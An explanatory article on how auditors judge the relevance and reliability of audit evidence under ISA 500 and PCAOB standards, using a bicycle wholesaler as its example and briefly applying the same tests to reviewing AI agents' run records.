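# Audit evidence: how auditors judge relevance and reliability, and how the same tests apply to AI agents

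## What an audit is and what counts as its evidence

An audit is an independent examination of the claims an organisation makes about itself. The most familiar kind is the audit of financial statements. Each year a company publishes accounts, and an outside accountant, the auditor, tests them and gives a written opinion on whether they follow a published set of accounting rules. Shareholders and lenders cannot go through the company's books themselves, so they rely on this opinion when deciding whether to invest or lend. Other auditors check whether a factory's quality system meets an international standard, or whether a government agency spent its money as the law requires.

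Auditors call the rules they measure against the criteria, and they call each claim the audited party makes an assertion. Most assertions are implicit. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, lists five categories of assertion. When the managers of a bicycle wholesaler print the line "Inventory: $4 million" in its accounts, they make a claim in each category. They claim that the bicycles existed on the date of the accounts (existence), that the figure includes all of them (completeness), that $4 million is the right amount (valuation), that the company owns them (rights and obligations), and that the accounts classify and describe them properly (presentation and disclosure).

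For transactions, existence becomes occurrence, meaning that every sale in the ledger took place. Occurrence and completeness cover opposite errors. A company violates occurrence by recording an invented sale and completeness by leaving a debt out of its books. Auditors may use different categories, as long as these let them identify the kinds of error that could arise.

### Errors, controls and assurance

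A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require. It can be a wrong amount, a wrong category or a missing note, and it can come from a slip or from fraud. Auditors look only for material misstatements, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. A common starting point for the threshold is five percent of profit before tax. If the wholesaler earns $2 million before tax, the threshold is $100,000, which is far more than a $300 mistake in the stationery budget but less than the error from recording $300,000 of bicycles that do not exist. An error well below the threshold can still be material if it hides that the company has broken the terms of its bank loan.

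A control is a procedure that the audited party runs to prevent errors, or to detect and correct them. The wholesaler might prevent some errors by requiring two signatures on any payment above $10,000, and catch others by having a clerk compare the ledger with the bank statement every month. Auditors care about controls because a figure from a well-controlled process is less likely to be wrong.

What the auditor offers at the end is reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. In the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), which is New Zealand's version of the international standard ISA 500, auditors reach reasonable assurance by collecting enough good evidence to bring audit risk down to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. Textbooks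 write it as a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the auditor starts work, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the error. If an auditor put the risk of material misstatement at 40 percent for the inventory figure and wanted an audit risk of no more than 5 percent, the procedures could miss a material error at most one time in eight (0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125). Most auditors grade the risks in words instead of exact numbers, and the XRB leaves it to professional judgement to decide when audit risk is low enough.

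### Seven ways to get evidence

The international and American standards list the same seven procedures. The descriptions below follow the PCAOB, and the examples come from the imaginary wholesaler.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines a record, a document or a physical asset | Reads the signed lease on the warehouse |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Watches the staff count the bicycles at year end |
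| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people inside or outside the company | Asks the sales manager why returns rose in December |
| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from another party | Writes to a bicycle shop, which replies that it owes the wholesaler $40,000 |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Multiplies quantities by unit costs and adds up the inventory list again |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats a procedure or control that the company's staff performed | Redoes the December comparison of ledger and bank statement from the original records |
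| Analytical procedures | Compares figures with what a plausible relationship would predict, and investigates large gaps | Finds a month in which sales doubled and freight costs stayed flat, and looks into it |

An auditor can use the same procedure for different purposes. Inspecting purchase invoices to see whether a manager approved them is a test of a control. Inspecting them to see whether the ledger shows the right price is a substantive procedure, which looks for misstatements directly. Reading them early in the audit to learn where errors are likely is risk assessment. The PCAOB allows one procedure to serve several of these purposes, provided the auditor achieves the objective of each.

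Inquiry is the easiest procedure on the list and the one the boards trust least. Asking questions may reveal a misstatement, but the answers alone are ordinarily not enough to show that there is none.

Timing can also affect what evidence an auditor can obtain. Companies sometimes throw away paper originals after scanning them, or overwrite files without keeping a backup. The XRB notes that in such cases the auditor may have to either ask the company to keep certain information or do the audit work while the information still exists.

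### The definition, and what follows from it

Under ISA 500, audit evidence is information "used by the auditor in arriving at the conclusions" on which the opinion is based. It includes the accounting records and information from other sources. The PCAOB defines it in nearly the same words and applies the definition to audits of a company's internal controls as well as its accounts.

Under both definitions, information is audit evidence only if the auditor uses it. A genuine invoice that no auditor has looked at is not audit evidence. The information doesn't have to come from this year's procedures. It can come from an earlier audit, provided the auditor has checked that it is still relevant and reliable (roughly, that it bears on the question and deserves trust), or from what the audit firm learned while deciding whether to take on the client.

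If evidence is defined as the information an auditor uses, then an awkward email that the auditor finds but leaves out of the reasoning would, read literally, not be evidence. Both boards prevent this by explicitly counting contradicting information as evidence. The PCAOB does so in the definition itself, while in ISA 500 the statement is in the explanatory material. Both also tell the auditor what to do about a conflict. Suppose the wholesaler's ledger shows a $60,000 sale on 30 December, but the warehouse log shows the bicycles leaving on 4 January. The log is evidence against the claim that the sale belongs in the old year. The auditor has to do whatever further work will resolve the conflict, and then consider how the result affects the rest of the audit. If the log is correct, other December sales may have the same problem.

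Missing information can be evidence too. The XRB text gives the example of managers refusing to provide a representation that the auditor has asked for. A representation is a written statement by the managers, for instance that they have handed over all the relevant records. Under ISA 580, a related standard, a refusal to sign certain core representations obliges the auditor to disclaim an opinion, that is, to report that no opinion is possible. The XRB rightly limits the point to "some cases", since an absence is informative when there was good reason to expect the thing. A missing delivery note for a large sale is evidence if every sale normally produces one, but it shows little about that sale if the company never wrote delivery notes.

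The distinction between information and evidence is harder to define, and standard setters have been working on it for several years. In 2022, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), published a draft titled *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence*. Its summary refers to "information intended to be used as audit evidence", which allows that some of this information may never become evidence. The IAASB has kept the idea since. Papers for a March 2026 meeting of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB, 2026) describe it as an "input-output model", in which information becomes evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, including procedures to evaluate its relevance and reliability.

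On this view, a bank statement in a shared folder becomes evidence only when the auditor has tested it, for example by obtaining the same balance directly from the bank and comparing the two. This is useful in practice when an audit file fills up with documents that the client supplied and nobody tested, because a reviewer then has grounds to say that the file contains very little evidence.

This evaluation is somewhat circular, however. To judge whether the bank statement is reliable, the auditor needs evidence, and that evidence was itself once information that somebody had to evaluate. The auditor has to stop somewhere, and must use judgement to decide where. Changes to one sentence in the drafts suggest that the IAASB found this difficult. According to staff at the AUASB, the Australian board, the March 2026 working draft dropped a sentence telling auditors that they need not consider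 the authenticity of every record they meet. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) shows that this reassurance was restored in the version released for comment in August.

Auditors have no rule that excludes evidence before they weigh it. They may consider second-hand or unsigned material, but they give it less weight because of its defects. In court, by contrast, rules of admissibility let a judge keep some material, including much hearsay, from the jury altogether.

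### Who writes the definitions

Six organisations write most of the relevant standards. Many countries adopt the IAASB's standards, usually with small local changes, and the PCAOB's apply to companies listed in the United States. Most other American companies are audited under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose section on audit evidence is AU-C 500. O'Reilly's *AU-C 500 Audit Evidence*, a guide for practitioners, describes how auditors under that section weigh particular attributes of information, partly to stay sceptical. The AICPA revised the section in SAS 142, which limits audit evidence to information to which the auditor has applied procedures. The AICPA adopted this limit before the IAASB did, and the PCAOB has not adopted it.

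The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules for audits of American government programmes in the Yellow Book. Besides relevance and reliability, the GAO asks for validity, meaning that the evidence is a reasonable basis for measuring the thing in question. This extra test makes sense when an auditor has to decide whether a job-training scheme works, because the figures may be accurate but measure the wrong thing.

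Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, follow the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors. Under these standards, they should gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information. Information is sufficient if a competent outsider could use it to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

ISO 19011 is the International Organization for Standardization's guideline for auditing management systems, such as those for quality or information security. It defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. This differs from the accountants' definitions because it excludes statements that nobody can check. Under the current ISA 500, such a statement may still be evidence, but it is weak, and the auditor has to decide how much weight to give it.

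### The unfinished revision of ISA 500

The IAASB last reviewed all of the ISA 500 now in force at the end of 2008, as part of a project to clarify its standards, and made some consequential changes in 2018. According to the memorandum in IAASB's *Proposed ISA 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2022), the board set up a working group in January 2019 to examine problems with the standard and approved a draft revision for public comment in September 2022.

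That draft did not become a standard. The AUASB had largely supported it, but its main reservations were that the draft paid too little attention to technology and that it added a questionable "stand-back", a requirement that the auditor pause and evaluate all the evidence together. Canada's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AASB) had discussed whether this duplicated the stand-back already in ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to risk. According to the AASB's project history, *Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the IAASB approved a joint project in December 2024 to revise ISA 500 together with ISA 330 and ISA 520, the standard on analytical procedures. The project no longer includes the new stand-back in ISA 500, and the overall conclusion on the evidence is to move to ISA 700, the standard on forming the opinion.

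The board unanimously approved new drafts of all three standards in June 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). It published them on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December 2026, according to the timeline in the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026). These drafts replace the 2022 text as the current proposal. In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims for final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027. The board expects them to take effect for accounting periods that begin at least about 18 months after approval, which would mean the middle of 2029 at the earliest, and the old definition applies until then.

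The 2026 draft of ISA 500 would keep the input-output idea but make the auditor's duties stricter. At present an auditor must "consider" the relevance and reliability of information. Under the draft, as the AUASB summarises it, the auditor would have to evaluate both, and support the judgement on reliability by either testing the controls over the information or performing other procedures. The draft of ISA 330 would also forbid auditors to design their work so that it favours supporting evidence or excludes contradicting evidence. That rule comes closer to dealing with the ignored email than anything now in ISA 500.

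The most debatable change in the package is also in ISA 330. Auditors must currently perform some substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk to be. The IAASB proposes to drop that rule because it believes a more rigorous risk assessment makes it unnecessary. AUASB staff objected that risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail, and noted that the PCAOB still requires substantive testing of material assertions even where the risk looks low. The objection has some force, because without the rule an auditor who wrongly rates an account as low risk would be less likely to discover the mistake.

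The IAASB plans to open a consultation in February 2027 on more drafts, covering ISA 505 (confirmations) and the part of ISA 501 on inventory.

### AI agents, harnesses and run records

The terms "assertion" and "evidence" also apply to software that acts on someone's behalf, such as an AI agent. An AI agent pursues a task with limited supervision by calling tools, such as programs that search the web, edit files or send messages. Its model only produces text, including requests to use a tool. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, carries out the tool calls, passes the results back to the model and usually writes the log.

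The run record is the stored account of what the agent did during one run. It typically holds the instructions, the model's messages and each tool call with its result. If a programmer asks an agent to fix faulty code, the run record might show that the agent opened two files, changed one, ran the tests and ended with the message "all tests pass". The audited party here is the agent and the team that runs it, and "all tests pass" is an assertion in the same sense as "Inventory: $4 million".

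## Relevance: whether evidence bears on the question asked

An accountant checking a $4 million inventory balance and a programmer checking an agent's claim that "all tests pass" both have to decide whether evidence bears on the claim before deciding whether to trust it. Auditors call this relevance. The XRB text of ISA 500 defines it as the "logical connection with, or bearing upon," the purpose of the procedure and, where appropriate, the assertion under consideration. The words "where appropriate" allow for procedures that have a purpose but don't test a particular assertion, such as reading board minutes early in the audit to learn where errors are likely. The PCAOB defines relevance as the relationship of evidence to the assertion, or to the objective of the control under test.

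Both definitions describe a relation between information and a question, so a document is relevant only to particular questions. A purchase invoice for 200 bicycles, initialed by a manager, bears on whether managers approve purchases, what the bicycles cost and whether the wholesaler owed the supplier money. It has almost no bearing on whether the bicycles are still in the warehouse, since the wholesaler may have sold them the next day. The auditor therefore needs a review objective, the question a given procedure has to answer, before judging whether the invoice is relevant.

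A useful check is to ask whether the result would probably look different if the assertion were false. Neither board writes this as a formula, but it is easy to put in terms of probability. If E is the result of the procedure and H is the assertion, then E is relevant to H when

P(E | H) ≠ P(E | not H)

If the two probabilities are equal, the auditor has no reason to become more or less confident in H after seeing E.

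The XRB's guidance on designing tests leads auditors to much the same check. For a substantive procedure, the auditor identifies the conditions that would constitute a misstatement in the assertion. For a test of a control, the auditor identifies the signs that staff did or didn't perform it. The wholesaler requires two signatures on payments above $10,000, so two authorised signatures dated before the payment are a sign that staff performed the control. A missing signature, or one added a week after the payment, is a deviation.

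According to the PCAOB, relevance depends on three things:

- the design of the procedure, in particular whether it tests the assertion or control directly and whether it looks for overstatement or understatement
- its timing
- the level of detail of the information

### Direction of testing

Suppose the wholesaler's ledger lists $4.0 million owed to suppliers on 31 December. The true figure is $4.3 million, because a clerk never entered an invoice for $300,000 of bicycles that arrived on 18 December. The auditor compares every item in the ledger with the supplier's invoice and the warehouse's receiving report. Every item agrees, because the only error is an invoice missing from the ledger.

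Examining more ledger items, or examining them more carefully, would not reveal this omission, so its detection risk in the audit risk formula is 100 percent. If the auditor had put the risk of a material omission at 40 percent, the audit risk from omissions would still be 40 percent after the testing.

To detect understatement, the XRB suggests that auditors check other sources: payments after the year end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and receiving reports that staff have not matched to an invoice. In the example, the wholesaler pays the supplier $300,000 on 22 January. The auditor traces the payment to the invoice, sees that the bicycles arrived on 18 December, and finds no entry for the debt in the December ledger. The supplier's December statement or the unmatched receiving report in the warehouse file would also have led the auditor to the missing entry.

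These sources can also miss debts. Later payments reveal only the debts that the company pays before the auditor finishes work. Suppliers' statements help only if the auditor asks the right suppliers. If the auditor chooses them from the balances in the ledger, a supplier whose only invoice is missing has no balance and gets no letter. Choosing from a list of everyone the company bought from during the year is safer.

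The missing $300,000 is three times the wholesaler's materiality threshold of $100,000. If staff included the bicycles in the year-end stock count but nobody recorded their cost, profit before tax is also $300,000 too high, and the reported $2 million should be $1.7 million.

Suppose the error is reversed, and the ledger includes an invented debt of $300,000. An auditor who starts from the ledger will find it, because there is no delivery behind the entry, but one who starts from the receiving reports will not, because there is no report for bicycles that never arrived.

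As a general rule, auditors test occurrence by working from the record to its support, which they call vouching, and test completeness by working from an independent source to the record, which they call tracing. They often use the same two sets of documents for both.

| Assertion | Start from | Look for | Error within reach | Error out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence of sales | Sales ledger | Dispatch note | Invented sale | Sale that nobody recorded |
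| Completeness of sales | Dispatch notes | Entry in the sales ledger | Sale that nobody recorded | Invented sale with no dispatch note |
| Existence of stock | Stock list | Bicycle in the warehouse | Listed bicycle that isn't there | Bicycle missing from the list |
| Completeness of stock | Bicycles in the warehouse | Line on the stock list | Bicycle missing from the list | Listed bicycle that isn't there |

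"Independent" here means independent of the record under test. The wholesaler's own staff write the receiving reports, but separately from the ledger, so a purchase missing from the ledger may still appear in the reports. Whether staff might have falsified both is a question of reliability. The same rule applies to AI agents. A reviewer who checks every tool call in a run record is testing occurrence, and will not find an action that the harness never logged.

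The XRB text goes a little too far when it describes tests of recorded payables as not relevant to understatement in either existence or valuation. That is right, or very nearly right, for an omitted debt. A ledger full of other mistakes might suggest that the clerks lose invoices too, but a clean ledger is little evidence that they don't. The claim is less convincing for valuation. If the clerk had entered the $300,000 invoice as $30,000, comparing the entry with the invoice would expose the error. But auditors often pick the largest balances to check, and the mistake would make this one look small, so they might not test it.

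### Evidence for one assertion but not another

Even when the auditor tests in the right direction, the result may be relevant to only one assertion. The XRB warns that evidence about one assertion, such as the existence of inventory, is no substitute for evidence about another, such as its valuation.

Suppose the wholesaler's stock list shows 3,000 electric bicycles that cost $1,000 each and 5,000 ordinary ones that cost $200 each, for a total of $4 million. The auditor watches the count, and all 8,000 bicycles are there. But 500 of the electric ones are a discontinued model for which shops will now pay only $600 each. Accounting rules generally require a company to value stock at the lower of its cost and what the company expects to get for it, so the $4 million is $200,000 too high. Another 300 electric bicycles might belong to the manufacturer, which has left them in the warehouse until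 someone buys them. If so, a further $300,000 should not be in the accounts.

The count was a good test of existence, but repeating it would not tell the auditor about either problem. Recent sales invoices would bear on the old model's value, and the contract with the manufacturer would bear on ownership. The same problem arises with financial assets. An auditor who inspects a share certificate has direct evidence that the shares exist, but not necessarily that the company owns them or that they are worth the amount in the accounts.

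According to the XRB, cash received after the year end may be evidence of existence and valuation, but not necessarily of cutoff, which means recording a transaction in the right period. Suppose the customer in the $60,000 sale recorded on 30 December pays in full on 25 January. The payment is strong evidence that the customer is real and that the debt was worth $60,000. But the customer would have paid the same amount whether the bicycles left the warehouse on 30 December or on 4 January, so the auditor needs the dispatch date and the terms of sale to determine which period the sale belongs in.

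Existence and cutoff are more closely linked than they appear in the XRB's example. If the sale took place on 4 January, the debt did not exist on 31 December, the date of the accounts. The payment therefore supports existence at the year end only if the auditor has also dealt with cutoff. The PCAOB's categories are neater here. They have no separate cutoff assertion because occurrence already means that the transaction took place during the given period.

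### Timing

An auditor who watches a stock count on 31 December has evidence about the stock on 31 December. If the count took place on 30 September, the auditor would also need evidence about the bicycles that came and went in the next three months. Both boards point out that observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching. This matters most for controls, because the auditor usually wants to know whether a control worked all year. Watching a clerk compare the ledger with the bank statement in March provides little evidence about July, when the clerk was on holiday.

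Evidence from an earlier audit can lose its relevance when the company changes how it works. Suppose the auditor tested the two-signature rule last year and found no exceptions, but in May the company moved to new payment software that lets one manager give both approvals. The result is still true of last year, but it is no longer relevant to how the company approves payments. The XRB accepts evidence from previous audits in certain circumstances, provided the auditor checks that it is still relevant. For a ten-year lease on the warehouse, it may be enough to check that nobody has amended or ended it.

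The IAASB intends to make this more explicit in its revision of ISA 330. According to the AUASB, the March 2026 working draft emphasised that auditors cannot use evidence from a prior period to show that controls over significant risks (the most serious risks of misstatement) are working. The draft also clarified the three-year period within which auditors must retest a control to keep relying on older evidence.

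### Level of detail

A total can be correct while the figures inside it are wrong. In the stock count, suppose the warehouse really holds 2,500 electric bicycles and 5,500 ordinary ones. The total is still 8,000, so an auditor who compares only the totals sees no difference, because the shortage of 500 electric bicycles and the surplus of 500 ordinary ones cancel out. But the stock cost $3.6 million (2,500 × $1,000 + 5,500 × $200), not $4 million, so the accounts are wrong by $400,000. The auditor would find the error only by counting each type separately.

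The PCAOB's standard used to tie relevance only to the design and timing of the procedure. In June 2024 the board added the level of detail, in amendments about software that analyses a company's electronic records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the PCAOB's rules, published the board's reasons in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). Auditors were increasingly running such software over every transaction in an account, and PCAOB staff had found cases in which auditors had not properly evaluated whether the company's data was relevant and reliable. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 accounts are the first to be audited under the new text.

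The board left auditors to decide how much detail they need, based on the risk, the assertion and the objective of the procedure. That seems right, since a count by type is detailed enough for the bicycles above but would be useless for finding one stolen bicycle with a known serial number. ISA 500 similarly requires auditors to evaluate whether information the company produced is precise and detailed enough for their purposes, but treats this as part of judging reliability. The PCAOB's choice to list detail under relevance is easier to defend, because the total of 8,000 bicycles was accurate and its only fault was that it did not answer the question about cost.

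When software covers every transaction, the auditor still needs to ask what the test shows. Some commenters on the PCAOB's proposal asked whether an auditor could stop after matching all invoiced quantities to all shipped quantities and finding no differences. The board declined to give a general answer but said the auditor might also need to examine other information, such as a sample of customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. Matching quantities doesn't show whether the prices were right, for example, and software that starts from the invoices will miss goods the company shipped but never billed.

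### One procedure, several purposes

The same amendments added the PCAOB's rule that a procedure with several purposes must achieve the objective of each. Auditors had long performed dual-purpose tests, but analytical software made them more common, and the PCAOB found that auditors were unsure whether they could use one analysis as evidence for more than one purpose.

In the board's example, an auditor uses the software to analyze a company's purchasing records for two purposes. The first is to see how much the company paid new suppliers, which may reveal a new risk. The second is to test whether the expenses occurred, by matching approved purchase orders with invoices and payments for each item. A list of new suppliers might achieve the first purpose, but it would not be evidence that a particular expense was genuine. If the data contain only recorded purchases, even a full match does not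 test completeness, so this analysis would not find the missing $300,000 invoice either.

The board's original proposal would have required auditors to "design and perform" the procedure to achieve each objective. Several commenters objected that auditors often discover a second use for a result only when they see it. For example, an auditor testing all of a company's sales might notice a group of transactions that look different from the rest, and reasonably use that discovery to reassess the risk. According to the SEC notice, the board had not meant to prevent this, and it dropped the word "design." Auditors may therefore use evidence for a purpose they hadn't planned, but they must still show in their files that the evidence is good enough for that purpose.

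### Relevance without reliability, and the reverse

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the wholesaler has left any debts out of its ledger. The bank writes directly to the auditor and confirms that the wholesaler had $1.2 million in its current account on 31 December. The letter is about as reliable as audit evidence gets, but it is irrelevant because the balance would be the same whether or not an unpaid invoice was missing from the ledger. Likewise, a benchmark score may accurately measure an AI agent's performance but have no bearing on whether the agent sent a particular refund.

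Now suppose the purchasing manager hands the auditor an unsigned spreadsheet titled "Invoices not yet entered". It is directly relevant because it concerns the debts the auditor is looking for. But the manager typed it that morning and will receive a bonus if profit stays above $1.9 million. The auditor should follow up any invoice on the list, but cannot conclude from it that no other invoices are missing.

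To be appropriate, evidence must be both relevant and reliable, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Checking relevance first usually saves time, because there is little point in authenticating a document that could not answer the question.

### Intended purpose in the 2026 draft

The IAASB (2026) listed a greater emphasis on the intended purposes of audit procedures among the main changes in its August 2026 drafts. ISA 500 already includes purpose in its definition of relevance, but that definition is in the explanatory material, and the requirement itself is only to consider relevance. The working draft that the AUASB described in March added a requirement that auditors evaluate whether the evidence meets each intended purpose of the procedure. Under such a rule, an auditor who had checked every item in the payables ledger and filed the work under "completeness" would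 have to compare the result with that purpose, and should notice that it doesn't fit.

The drafts also make reliability depend partly on purpose. According to the AUASB's summary of the August text, auditors would judge which attributes of reliability, such as accuracy or completeness, matter for the procedure's intended purpose. A list of unpaid invoices with a few wrong amounts might be good enough for identifying which suppliers to contact, but not for calculating the total debt. Auditors would therefore have to settle the purpose before they could judge either relevance or reliability.

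The clearest practical effect may be on analytical procedures. The draft of ISA 520 would define a substantive analytical procedure as one meant to detect a material misstatement in an assertion. The auditor would have to form an expectation precise enough to do that, and investigate any difference above a threshold no higher than performance materiality. Auditors set performance materiality below materiality so that several small errors they miss are less likely to add up to a material one. If the wholesaler's auditor had set it at $75,000, a comparison of sales with freight costs that ignored gaps of up to $150,000 would not qualify as a substantive analytical procedure, though the auditor could still use it alongside other tests.

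AUASB staff wanted the IAASB to go further. Their March paper suggested guidance that the threshold should be lower when the auditor breaks a population into parts, and that auditors should not raise it after differences appear. Both suggestions are sensible. If the auditor compares sales month by month and accepts a gap of $75,000 in each, the gaps could add up to $900,000 over the year without the auditor investigating any of them. And an auditor who raises the threshold after finding a difference is changing the test to fit the result.

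If read strictly, the word "intended" could still draw the objection that the PCAOB heard in its own consultation, that auditors do not always know at the outset what a result will be useful for. The IAASB could avoid this by stating in the final standard that an auditor may adopt a new purpose later, as long as the evidence then meets that purpose.

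## Reliability: how far evidence can be trusted

The purchasing manager's list of unentered invoices was relevant to the missing debts, but the auditor had little reason to trust it. Reliability is the degree of trust that information deserves. Under the XRB text of ISA 500, it depends on the information's source and nature, and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it, including any controls over how the company prepares and keeps the information. The PCAOB names the same three factors. The source is whoever produced the information. Its nature is its form, such as a letter, a spoken answer or a count of bicycles. The circumstances also include who handled the information on its way to the auditor and what those people stood to gain.

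Suppose the wholesaler claims to have $1.2 million in the bank. The auditor might see that figure in a letter directly from the bank, or in a PDF statement that the finance director forwarded. The two documents may look equally official, but only the PDF passed through the director, who could have edited it.

The difference can be expressed with the probabilities from the discussion of relevance, although neither board does so. Let H be the claim that the money is there and E the document showing $1.2 million. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the money is missing after the auditor has seen the document is

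P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) ÷ [P(E | not H) × P(not H) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that money a company reports having in the bank is missing. If the money is there, the auditor would receive a document confirming it 98 percent of the time, whether the document is a letter sent directly by the bank or a PDF supplied by a director. If the money is missing, a false letter might still arrive directly from the bank 1 percent of the time, while a dishonest director might produce a convincing PDF 50 percent of the time. The bank's letter would lower the auditor's suspicion from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the PDF would lower it only to about 5.4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should ask how likely the same document would be to turn up if the claim were false.

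### Five generalisations and their exceptions

The XRB text gives five rules of thumb for judging reliability. The PCAOB gives four, leaving out the preference for documents over spoken evidence.

Evidence from an independent source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. An outsider usually gains nothing from making the wholesaler's accounts look better, and a dishonest manager would have to recruit that outsider to fake the evidence. But an outsider may not know the facts. If the auditor asks a bicycle shop to confirm that it owes $40,000, a new clerk who can't see the supplier accounts may sign just because the form already shows that amount. For this reason, the PCAOB's rule prefers a "knowledgeable source that is independent of the company". The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider any disclaimers. A bank that confirms a balance but accepts no responsibility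 for the figure gives weaker evidence than one that confirms it outright.

Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. Controls catch mistakes, and they force a clerk who wants to cheat to find an accomplice. They protect less against managers. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the IAASB's new fraud standard, managers are often able to manipulate the records or override the controls that stop other employees. If the wholesaler's finance director has the administrator password, a test that finds no problems with the clerks' access rights is good evidence that no clerk altered the ledger, but little evidence about whether the director did.

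Auditors also prefer evidence that they obtain directly. Watching a clerk compare the ledger with the bank statement is better than asking whether the clerk does it, because the person answering may be mistaken or lying. However, both boards warn that people may behave differently when watched, so the clerk may be careful only on the day of the visit. Auditors can also misunderstand what they see. An auditor who counts 500 sealed cartons labelled as electric bicycles has direct evidence of the cartons but not of the bicycles. If 80 cartons are empty, a report from an independent mechanic who opened them all would be much more useful, even though it is indirect.

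Auditors prefer documents to spoken evidence partly because memories change. In the XRB's example, a record written during a meeting is more reliable than a later spoken account of it. The writer also did not yet know which details would matter to the auditor. The rule fails when the document leaves something out. Suppose a contract shows that the wholesaler sold 300 bicycles to a shop with no right of return, but the sales manager admits to the auditor in conversation that the shop can send them all back. The admission deserves serious attention, especially since it damages the manager's own sales figures. The auditor could ask the shop to confirm in writing whether such a side agreement exists.

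Original documents are generally more reliable than copies because somebody may have changed the content during copying, and a scan can hide signs of alteration such as erased ink. But originals can also be forged. A scan that staff made on the day of delivery, and that nobody can overwrite, may be more reliable than a paper original left in an unlocked drawer for ten months. Both boards therefore make the reliability of a copy depend on the controls over its conversion and storage. The distinction between originals and copies hardly applies to many modern records, since an order that a customer places online never has a paper original.

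The XRB text says that these generalisations are "subject to important exceptions" because source, nature and circumstances all affect reliability. Each rule covers one feature and assumes that the others are equal, which they rarely are in practice. A photocopy of a bank's letter comes from a better source than the company's own original ledger but is in a less reliable form, and the boards do not rank the rules against each other. The auditor therefore has to work out how a particular document could be false, who could make it so, and whether they would have a reason to.

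### Attributes of reliability

Auditors can also judge reliability more precisely by breaking it into separate attributes. The AUASB lists five from the August 2026 draft of ISA 500: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The AICPA had already used four of these in SAS 142, where the item on bias refers specifically to management bias. The table explains the attributes, with examples from the wholesaler.

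| Attribute | Question for the auditor | How the information might fail | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the details right? | A genuine invoice shows the wrong quantity | AICPA, IAASB draft |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | A list of unpaid invoices leaves out one supplier | AICPA, IAASB draft |
| Authenticity | Is it what it appears to be, without unauthorised changes? | Someone has edited a bank statement | AICPA, IAASB draft |
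| Absence of bias | Has anyone slanted it? | The sales manager forecasts demand using only the best months | AICPA, IAASB draft |
| Credibility | Does the source deserve belief? | A price list comes from an unknown website | IAASB draft |

Evidence can have some of these attributes and lack others. If the supplier's own staff typed 200 bicycles instead of 20, the invoice is authentic but inaccurate. A forged copy of a real invoice might be accurate in every detail without being authentic. Checking that the invoice came from the supplier therefore doesn't confirm the quantity, or vice versa.

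Credibility is the least distinct of the five, because the usual reasons to believe a source are that it is accurate and unbiased. It is still useful when an auditor knows something about the source but can't test the information itself.

The AUASB emphasises that the table in the draft is not a checklist, because the attributes that matter vary with the purpose of the procedure. An auditor who uses last year's inflation rate to estimate rents needs to know that the rate is accurate, but would gain little from writing a paragraph on its authenticity. In its comments on the earlier draft, the AUASB complained that the explanatory material seemed out of proportion to the standard's 14 requirements, with most of it devoted to relevance, reliability and their attributes. The criticism was fair, because a long list encourages auditors to fill in every box, including the ones that make no difference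 to the test.

### Information the company produces

Auditors often test lists and reports from the audited party's own systems. Paragraph 9 of ISA 500 requires them to evaluate whether this information is reliable enough for their purposes. Where necessary, they obtain evidence about whether it is accurate and complete, and check whether it is precise and detailed enough.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether two managers signed every payment above $10,000. A clerk produces a report of 400 such payments, the auditor picks 50 at random, and all 50 have two signatures. But the wholesaler made 460 large payments, and the report left out the 60 that went through a second bank account. The auditor's sample was accurate for the payments in the report, but it could not have included any of the missing 60.

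The auditor could have found the gap by comparing the total in the report with the payments on the statements for every bank account, or by checking the settings the clerk used and running the report again. The XRB gives a similar warning about testing an incomplete list of payments for authorisation. It also notes that an auditor who estimates revenue by multiplying standard prices by recorded sales volumes relies on the prices being accurate and the volumes being both accurate and complete.

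The PCAOB's AS 1105.10 requires the auditor to test either the accuracy and completeness of information produced by the company or the controls over its accuracy and completeness. Where relevant, these controls include information technology general controls, such as limits on who can change the accounting software, and automated application controls, such as a program that rejects an invoice with no purchase order. ISA 500 also lets auditors test controls, and it allows them to check the information as part of the main procedure when the two are closely connected. For example, an auditor who traces every item on a short list to outside documents is already checking the items for accuracy, but still needs another test for items missing from the list.

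The same duty is a natural starting point for a reviewer of an AI agent, because the audited party usually produces the run record.

### Outside information that arrives through the company

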